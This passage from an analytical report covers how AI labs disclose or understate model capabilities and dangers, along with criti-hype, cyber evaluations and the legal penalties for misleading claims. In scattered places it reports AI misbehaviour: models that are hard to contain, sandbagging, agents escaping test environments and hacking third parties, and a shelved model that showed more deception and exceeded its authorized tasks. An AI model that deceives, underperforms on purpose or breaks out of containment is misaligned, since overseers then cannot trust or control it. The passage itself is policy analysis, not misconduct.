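| 30% | 30% | 66% | 99% |

A tester who allows one try would call the model in the middle row nearly harmless, while one who allows twelve would call it capable. The right number of tries depends on the danger being tested. Twelve is realistic for hacking, because a hacker can see whether an attack worked and try again. Someone following instructions for growing a virus may not find out for weeks that the instructions were wrong, and may never learn which step was wrong, so a single try is closer to the truth.

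OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 a generous twelve tries at each hacking puzzle, but the model solved only 16% of the college-level puzzles and 2% of the professional ones.

Refusals can also pull a score down. Labs train models to turn down dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a test question is marked wrong. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or deflected 30% of the questions on one of OpenAI's biology tests. If a model like that gets 60% of the questions it answers right, it scores 42%, though someone who found a way around the refusals would get 60%. OpenAI now counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which would give this model 72%. This method errs on the side of caution, and a company trying to get low scores would not have chosen it.

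Outside testers are supposed to correct for weak elicitation, but they often have less to work with than the company does. METR had seven days with an earlier version of GPT-4.5 and ran it in a harness tuned for a different model, o1. It found that the model could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time. METR warned in the system card that testing a finished model supports only limited assurances, and suggested testing models during development and checking for sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming). In the same card, OpenAI called its own results a "lower bound" and said that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more capability.

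That admission is honest but awkward, because a threshold is meant to rule out danger. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but it can show that a model is safe only if the company also gives some idea of how much higher the true figure might be.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, made a broader version of this complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He found that companies often report that a model did well on dangerous tasks, then conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability without explaining why. Weak elicitation leaves that conclusion even less well supported. The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), addresses such complaints with a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Among other things, a company should state which version of the model it tested, how it tried to draw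 out the model's ability, how human experts did on the same questions, and how it interpreted the results. Reviewers can then score a system card item by item.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card is mixed by that measure. It includes human scores that help readers interpret the models' results. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the median score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%, and every model scored lower. On 350 questions about virology, every model beat the median expert's 22.1%. Despite these conflicting results, OpenAI treats the model as High for biology "as we did for other models" in the series, and doesn't say which result, if any, would have changed its decision. This omission doesn't make the model look less capable, since the rating was already High, but it would matter a great deal in a card that gave a low rating.

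Nobody has published evidence that a lab deliberately tested a model badly to keep its danger scores down. Readers can roughly check whether danger scores are understated by comparing the launch table with the system card released the same day. If the company used maximum reasoning effort and its best harness for the scores in the launch table, but lower effort and a plainer harness for the danger scores in the system card, the danger scores are too low by its own standards.

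### Stronger models kept inside

A company can also say nothing about a model. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

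California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, so a lab can legally keep quiet about a model it uses only internally. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from such models, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may therefore know about a model that customers, investors and rivals have only heard rumours of.

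This is close to a private briefing, which is nearly worthless according to two-audience theory, but here the ban on misleading statements gives officials some reason to believe what they hear.

A company's silence about unreleased models also affects how to read its claims about the models it sells. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The words "broadly deployed" allow for a stronger model that OpenAI had not widely released. Elsewhere, OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model without that qualifier. It is not public whether OpenAI had a better model at the time. The Axios report came nearly twelve weeks later and doesn't establish what existed in September.

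If a stronger model did exist, the unqualified claim both exaggerated Astra's position and concealed how far the company had got. This matters little to customers, who can't buy the internal model anyway, but more to officials, rivals and anyone else judging the pace of progress from launch posts, because the posts would lag behind the strongest existing models by an unknown and perhaps growing margin.

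A lab may stay silent about a model for safety rather than commercial reasons. If employees are right that the strongest models are unsafe, a careful company should hold them back, and publishing their scores might only push rivals to hurry. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is holding back a model for safety or to avoid scrutiny.

### Ordinary reasons for a modest description

Several of the cases where labs said little can be explained without assuming they wanted to avoid rules. Testing takes money and time. For a single system card, OpenAI ran each hacking puzzle 16 times and used comparison scores from dozens of scientists, and a lab that releases a new version every few weeks can't sensibly repeat all of that for each one. GPT-4.1 was cheaper to run than GPT-4.5 and weaker than o3, so OpenAI may have skipped its system card to spend the effort elsewhere.

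Some updates really are small, and California's legislators accepted this when they required new reports only for substantial modifications. If labs had to publish a full report for every bug fix, people would soon stop reading the reports. But a version name is a poor guide to the size of an update, as the step from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 showed.

A company may also not know how strong its model is. The phrase "we cannot rule out" describes what imperfect tests can establish near a threshold, though it can sound evasive. Anthropic had said something similar in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them. In both cases the company was unsure and chose the more expensive option, which is the opposite of what the motive to understate predicts.

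The cost explanation fits GPT-4.1 and partly fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google clearly found the money to promote that model. It fits worst when a company tells customers that an ability has improved greatly but tells officials that the same ability has changed little. Of the four releases, only Google's comes close to this, because the early warning about cyberattacks concerned a model that Google was advertising as its best.

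### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI disclosed the possible dangers of GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, which is evidence against the idea that labs routinely play down dangerous models. On 7 August 2026, nearly four weeks before anyone could buy the model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It said it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests run over the previous few days. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met its Critical threshold. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human help.

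The rating was a burden for OpenAI because it required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI also announced it in a summer when the government had already taken one company's models off the market. In August, OpenAI could have waited for more evidence without breaking any public rule.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since backed the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

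The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The test also covered only one undefended network, while OpenAI's definition refers to "many well-protected systems". But Sol always failed and Astra always succeeded, which is the kind of difference a change of rating ought to reflect. The institute concluded that its results support a Critical rating for both newer models.

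A single candid rating from one company doesn't show that other companies are candid. A lab also has less to gain from understating an ability that a government tester will measure within months, so Astra is a better guide to abilities that outsiders check than to those that only the company tests. A warning this dramatic may also impress buyers, which makes it weaker evidence that the company made a sacrifice than the safeguards alone would suggest.

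## Do warnings of danger work as advertising?

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, it warned officials that the model was dangerous and also told buyers that it was powerful. Critics of the industry argue that AI companies profit from such warnings because they are also claims about how good the product is.

Warnings of danger that work as advertising are usually called criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mainly complaining about academics and journalists who accepted companies' inflated claims about a technology and wrote about them with fear instead of excitement. The newer complaint is that AI companies produce this kind of criticism themselves.

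### GPT-2

The first well-known case came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI published a small version but held back the full model, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale. Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought the model too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and complained that nobody outside could check its claims.

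OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two master's students at Brown University had published their own replication, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI's February 2019 warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm that earned a lot of free publicity. But OpenAI was then a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and it had described the model's staged release as an experiment in how labs should handle risky models. It set up a for-profit arm the next month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, though nobody has shown that the warning helped bring in the money. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a lab sincerely overestimated a danger or invented it.

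### Two versions of the argument

Some critics think the warnings are false. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe AI as elaborate autocomplete and try to debunk talk of existential risk. The writer Richard Seymour posted in September 2026 that the risk was "100 percent bullshit" and that the industry had used such claims for years as a PR game.

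Seymour was more careful in print. His Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) discusses Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. It also discusses Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Seymour accepts that both men believe what they say, but he objects that the belief helps the industry. He argues that if AI is thought powerful enough to destroy everyone, it also seems to deserve a huge share of society's money, and the danger becomes a reason for careful people to build it before careless ones do.

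Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, takes a similar view in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), without accusing anyone of lying. He argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and that it helps sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to. Companies hoping to be worth a trillion dollars need investors to believe they are selling something extraordinary.

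This version is hard to refute because it makes no claim about motives. But it assumes that investors or customers take danger as a sign of quality, and Serazio doesn't show that they do. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies prefer to sell a helpful assistant when they pay for the public's attention. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, and talk of extinction is unlikely to make it more popular. Investors may react differently from the public, but evidence on that is missing.

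### The reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists three cynical explanations for why AI companies warn of danger, all of which he thinks are clearly wrong. They are that companies want to advertise their products, to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments that only a few big firms should be allowed to build AI.

His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. A 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, found that over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann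 LeCun, the only one of the three "godfathers of deep learning" who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

Academics also gain if people think their field is important, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey. But academics have a much weaker motive than companies do, and people who give up shares so they can criticize their employer are not advertising it.

Alexander's second argument is that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that labs form a coalition to avoid such a race. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,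 kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence about the motives behind a particular announcement, because a chief executive with a sincere lifelong worry still has a marketing department and chooses when and how strongly to voice that worry.

Alexander also thinks that warning of danger would be "incredibly dumb" as a plot, and events in 2026 give his view some support. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the US had a strict new safety regime. A company that wanted rules to protect it from smaller rivals would not want this bill.

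Leigh Phillips, answering critics like Seymour in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026), accepts that the criti-hype argument seems reasonable after the hype about cryptocurrency and the Metaverse and so many predicted disasters that never came. But false alarms don't show that a danger is imaginary. Phillips thinks people should change their minds when the facts change, as when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The criti-hype argument bears only on whether a warning helps sales, which is separate from whether it is true.

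### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test of these accounts because Anthropic made specific claims about it, outsiders checked many of them, and a version went on general sale nine weeks later.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic didn't plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software.

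Anthropic promised these organizations up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The credits helped defenders, but they were also a large free trial for the kind of customer Anthropic most wants, and presumably cost the company less than their list price.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented the evidence in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They describe putting the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and asking it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

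In another test, Mythos Preview tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded 181 times, a rate of 72%, while Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. But according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the test setup left out some of Firefox's defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

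Over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unfixed, so it couldn't describe them without helping attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of its reports. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that can't be used to work out what the document says. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can check that it matches its hash. This makes the claim harder to fake than one with no evidence, though a matching hash proves only that Anthropic had the report in April, not that the flaw was serious.

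The figure of "thousands" was an extrapolation. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they couldn't be certain about the rest, but that there would be thousands of severe flaws if the results held. Anthropic announced the number without that condition, which went somewhat beyond its evidence.

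### What outsiders found

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected to the 198 reviews and added that many of the flaws were in older software or impossible to exploit. The security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, was more precise. He wrote that Anthropic had shown its successes but not how often the model flagged code that was fine. A tool that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them.

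Anthropic partly answered this in May. According to Build Fast with AI, a vendor's blog that relayed the company's figures, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated an estimated 6,202 of them severe. Independent firms checked 1,752 of the flaws rated severe and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as rated. If that sample is typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 were severe. "Thousands" was therefore about right, although the model's severity ratings were less accurate than the 89% in April suggested.

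Finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes them. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was still withholding the details. He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Good evidence supports that last point. flyingpenguin (2026), a blog very hostile to Anthropic, reported that Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, had reproduced the discovery with Opus 4.6 and with a freely downloadable model, using his own harness. A flaw is easier to find once someone else has found it, but Provos's setup also found new ones.

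The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The Decoder later reported that the newer version Anthropic had given its partners finished in six of ten attempts.

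The most useful review of this evidence is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates the two skills that Anthropic's announcement combined. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to exploit flaws, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead. Some of the confusion arose because early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos.

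Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. The number of severe vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organizations rose to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found as many with the same spending. The most demanding test was probably curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. The model found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Its advantage seems to be that it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at judging which flaws matter.

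Anthropic's warning was well supported on the model's ability to exploit flaws, but less so on its ability to find them. By May, GigaLaw's *Hacking Fears Created by Anthropic's Mythos Appear Overstated* reported that the early alarm looked exaggerated. But Anthropic had restricted the model to organizations it trusted, so we can't infer from a quiet month what would have happened if everyone had been able to use it. Simon Willison, who has no stake in the company, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

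### From warning to product

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) offered access to about 150 more organizations. The company wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic now said the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

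Anthropic later wrote that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the safeguards evidently existed on 2 June. The company may have been waiting for the test results, or it may have meant that it still lacked safeguards precise enough to avoid interfering with harmless users. But a customer who read the first statement would have expected a much longer wait.

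Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from a model too disruptive for the public to a public version in under three months, at twice the price of its Opus models. This sequence fits the advertising theory well, because showing people a product they can't have and then selling it to them is an old sales technique.

The evidence is also consistent with sincere warnings, because Anthropic said in April that it would release models of this class once it had safeguards, and it later did so. The safeguards also made the product worse. Fable 5 passed requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic itself said that many users complained.

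The warnings then hurt Anthropic. The government's export-control order of 12 June forced it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic played down the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the report behind the order showed someone using Fable to find a few simple flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. Three days earlier, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world".

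The two statements don't contradict each other, since one is about the model at full strength and the other is about a single demonstration. But the company stressed strength to customers and ordinariness to officials. Access returned at the end of June, according to Fortune (2026). The suspension shows that a warning can cost a company sales, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was sincere in April, because a company that issued the warning as advertising might not have foreseen the lost sales.

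### Muse Spark

In July and August 2026, several labs disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. In the newsletter article *Meta pinned its model breakout on Irregular*, Scott treats such disclosures as advertising. He reports that Meta said its model Muse Spark had escaped and hacked a third party. His main evidence is the timing, since Meta, which was spending heavily to catch up with its rivals, announced Muse Spark 1.2 just as the news was spreading.

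Disclosing an incident near a launch is weak evidence of advertising, because labs release something every few weeks and almost any disclosure will fall near a launch. Meta also blamed the escape on a mistake by Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, and Anthropic blamed the same firm for three incidents of its own. A company trying to impress people with its model's cunning would be unlikely to say that a mistake had made the escape easier. Meta made its disclosure after OpenAI, so it may have thought the story would come out anyway.

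### What a sincere warning should cost

A warning issued purely to boost sales should earn the company more than it costs, while a sincere warning should sometimes lead the company to give up sales.

Suppose that holding a model back earns a lab $100 million in publicity, and that a disaster after release would cost it $50 billion. A lab that puts the chance of disaster at 1% expects to lose $500 million by releasing the model. A lab that privately puts it at 0.1% expects to lose $50 million. What each does depends on the sales it would give up:

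| Sales lost by holding back | Lab that believes its warning | Lab that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Holds back | Holds back |
| $300 million | Holds back | Releases |
| $700 million | Releases | Releases |

A lab's decision to release or withhold a model reveals its beliefs about the danger only when withholding it is moderately expensive. If withholding is cheap, a cynical lab does it for the publicity. If it is very expensive, even a worried lab releases the model, so a release doesn't prove that earlier warnings were insincere.

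Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview may have belonged in the first row. When the company launched Fable 5, it intended to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough computing capacity. A lab that can't serve everyone who wants its best model loses little by temporarily restricting access.

Whether a warning works as advertising also depends on the kind of danger. "Our model can break into any operating system" is a boast to a reader who wants a strong model. It is much harder to see how "Our model deceives its users" would sell anything, because it describes a defect in the product.

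### Shelved and delayed models

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, is a case of the second kind. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

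That makes poor advertising, but withholding the model isn't clearly a sacrifice. Companies don't want an AI agent on their systems that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have withheld the model purely to protect its reputation. The delay probably cost OpenAI money, since it had already paid to train the model, but the gap in its product line was short because it kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

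On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Sceptics can say that Anthropic gives up very little by delaying training. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it had a new product to sell. Chips that aren't training a model can presumably serve customers. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

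That estimate measures how much safety the delay adds, not what it costs Anthropic. If the next model would add $500 million a month to revenue, launching it six weeks late would cost roughly $700 million, even if the world got only two extra days. The release pause could cost more, because it has no end date and rivals haven't promised to wait. It is the best evidence so far that a lab will give up revenue to act on its warnings, but the strength of that evidence depends on how long the pause lasts, since a pause that ends just as the next model is ready would cost almost nothing.

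### Sincere and profitable

People who expect AI to become enormously powerful have a reason both to start an AI company and to fear the technology. Investors fund founders who hold that expectation, so the industry can end up with leaders who are rich and sincerely afraid of AI. Because the same belief produces both the fear and the sales pitch, the fact that a warning helps a company is weak evidence about whether the people who wrote it believe it.

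Profit can still influence which sincere fears the public hears about, and how. OpenAI announced Astra's hacking ability in its own posts, while the news that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive came out in *The Wall Street Journal*.

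## What penalties follow a misleading claim?

A company that misleads people about a model can lose customers, lose a lawsuit or be contradicted by an outside tester. Most of these checks exist to stop sellers from promising too much, and few work against a company that says too little.

### Customers who leave

Customers can try a released model on their own work and cancel if it disappoints, but whether they notice an exaggeration depends on its size. A customer would have to run about 2,000 tasks on each of two models to have an 80% chance of telling a 74% success rate from a 70% one, at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the rates were 98% and 53%, about ten tasks on each would be enough. Customers can therefore punish a gross exaggeration quickly, but they will rarely notice the few points that a lab gains by publishing its best run.

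The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't judge quality. In his example, used-car buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and average quality falls.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea with AI systems. Each of 330 people recruited online made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each one themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were meant to be right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group.

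Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, but a third of the lemons also carried the high-accuracy label, much as a weak model can do well on a benchmark. A third version, which the researchers ran only with nine lemons, also showed the quality of each system's training data, which gave the lemons away. The settings imply these chances of a correct answer, against about 55% for a person working alone:

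| Lemons among the ten systems | Picking any system | Picking one labelled accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

With six lemons, the label should make the AI systems worth using, and participants with labels got about 0.8 more decisions in ten right than those without. The gain was about 1.2 with three lemons and too small to distinguish from chance with nine. The labels helped people choose better systems but didn't make them use AI more often. Participants who could identify the one good system with certainty got three more decisions in ten right than those who saw only names, yet they still handed over only 58% of their decisions to AI.

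Participants found out after every decision whether the answer was correct, but their guesses about how many systems were lemons barely improved. Real customers often get no such feedback.

The experiment suggests that even an imperfect score is worth publishing, as long as bad products aren't too common. But sellers could not tune a bad system to earn a better label, as labs can with a benchmark, so the experiment probably overstates how much labels help. It probably also understates how well repeat customers fare, because the ten systems changed after each decision. Nobody could stay with a system that had worked, and sellers had no reputation to lose, whereas reputation keeps the abler firms honest in Choi and colleagues' model.

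Large buyers can demand more than a label, but they don't always get it. A coalition of American state and local governments asks AI vendors to fill in a FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about how a system works and how the vendor tested it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people who write or use them. Vendors often treated the form as marketing or as a harmless chore, and their answers often lacked the detail about testing that officials needed. Some were guarded because they worried about lawsuits and about competitors reading their answers. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete and leaves each government to judge whether it is accurate.

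Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation. A city that also runs its own trial will learn more from it than from the forms.

A company that understates its model's coding skills loses sales, so the market discourages this. The market does very little to discourage companies from understating a model's dangers, since a low danger score deters few customers.

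### Fraud, forecasts and puffery

Investors have stronger rights than customers. The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. An investor who sues must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would care about. The investor must also show that they relied on the statement, at least indirectly through the share price, and lost money because of it.

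The law treats claims about size, timing and meaning differently. A claim about size, such as a test score, is a statement of fact, so a false one can be fraud. Claims about timing are usually forecasts. Under a 1995 law, investors who sue a listed company over a forecast generally lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings or companies that don't yet file public reports, although courts have developed a narrower protection for forecasts that come with warnings. Anthropic's forecasts have therefore been better protected since it listed than OpenAI's are.

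Claims about what a release means carry the least legal risk, because courts usually dismiss them as puffery. "Welcome to the AGI era" would almost certainly count. "The world's most intelligent model" is less clearly puffery, because OpenAI printed it above a table of scores. In a similar case in 2000, an American appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became misleading when the company ran it with advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't proved that the claim influenced customers.

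AI labs could sue each other under the same false-advertising law. They are well placed to spot an unfair comparison, but a lab that sued would have to defend its own charts in court. When an OpenAI employee complained about xAI's Grok 3 chart, the reply was that OpenAI had done the same.

Shareholders can sue over claims a company makes when it announces a product. In November 1982 Apple announced a disk drive for its forthcoming Lisa computer and said the drive had been extensively tested. Internal tests had found it slow and unreliable. Lisa sold badly, the share price fell, and shareholders sued. In 1989 an appeals court rejected most of their claims because investors already knew about Lisa's risks from wide press coverage, but it allowed a trial over the drive. In 1991 a jury held two Apple executives liable for about $100 million but cleared the company. The judge threw out the verdict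 within months, and the case later settled for much less.

Lawsuits against software companies that settled between 1989 and 1994 cost them a mean of $7.2 million. That was a serious amount for a software firm of the time but would be trivial for a leading AI lab.

Under the Lisa ruling, if an independent tester publishes a lower score on the day of an AI launch, investors will find it harder to argue that the company's higher score deceived them. Outside tests may therefore reduce a company's legal risk even though they embarrass it.

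Securities law can also punish understatement. In the late 1970s the manufacturer Basic falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who had sold at the lower price sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let them argue that the denials had deceived the market. A listed lab that falsely denied having a much stronger internal model could face a similar suit. But in a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the Court ruled that pure silence doesn't break Rule 10b-5, even when another rule required the company to speak. A lab that never mentions its internal model is therefore fairly safe, unless it trades its own shares while keeping the secret.

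### The regulators' cases

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors, and it calls false claims about AI "AI washing". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what companies tell consumers, and state attorneys general can bring similar cases. The table gives the authorities' account of each case. Several of the companies settled without admitting the allegations.

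| Company and authority | Claim | What the authority said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC, 2024 | Its investment AI learned from clients' own data | It didn't | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, SEC, 2024 | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | The firm couldn't support this | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation, SEC, 2025 | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | No fine |
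| Founder of Nate, SEC and federal prosecutors, 2025 | Its shopping app completed over 90% of purchases automatically | Effectively 0% | Criminal charges |
| DoNotPay, FTC, 2024 | Its AI could do the work of a human lawyer | The firm had never tested this | $193,000 |
| IntelliVision, FTC, 2024 | It trained its face recognition on millions of faces | Images of about 100,000 people | No payment |
| Workado, FTC, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | 53% on general text | No payment |
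| Pieces Technologies, Texas, 2024 | Severe errors in fewer than 1 in 100,000 medical summaries | The figure was probably inaccurate | No payment |

These are mostly small firms, and none trains frontier models. Nate, the most serious case, had raised more than $42 million from investors while workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Fines like these would be negligible for a big lab. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it took in the equivalent of Delphia's fine in under two minutes.

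The overstatements in these cases are also much larger than those in launch tables. Workado overstated its product's accuracy by 45 points, when the actual accuracy was close to chance. Regulators may have chosen such cases because they are easy to prove. A lab whose score is two points too high can attribute the error to noise, probably correctly.

The FTC's standard is stricter than the test for fraud because the agency doesn't have to prove intent. An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a claim before making it, so DoNotPay was at fault for having no tests. But the penalties for a first offence are weak. Workado had to stop making claims it couldn't support, keep its evidence, and notify its customers. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it much harder for the FTC to recover customers' money, and the agency usually can't fine a company until the company breaks an earlier order. After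 that, each violation can cost more than $50,000.

Maximum penalties are larger outside the United States. Since April 2025, Britain's competition authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. America's advertising industry also regulates itself, but its decisions are only recommendations. Apple reluctantly complied with one about Siri, and a company that ignores one risks a referral to the FTC.

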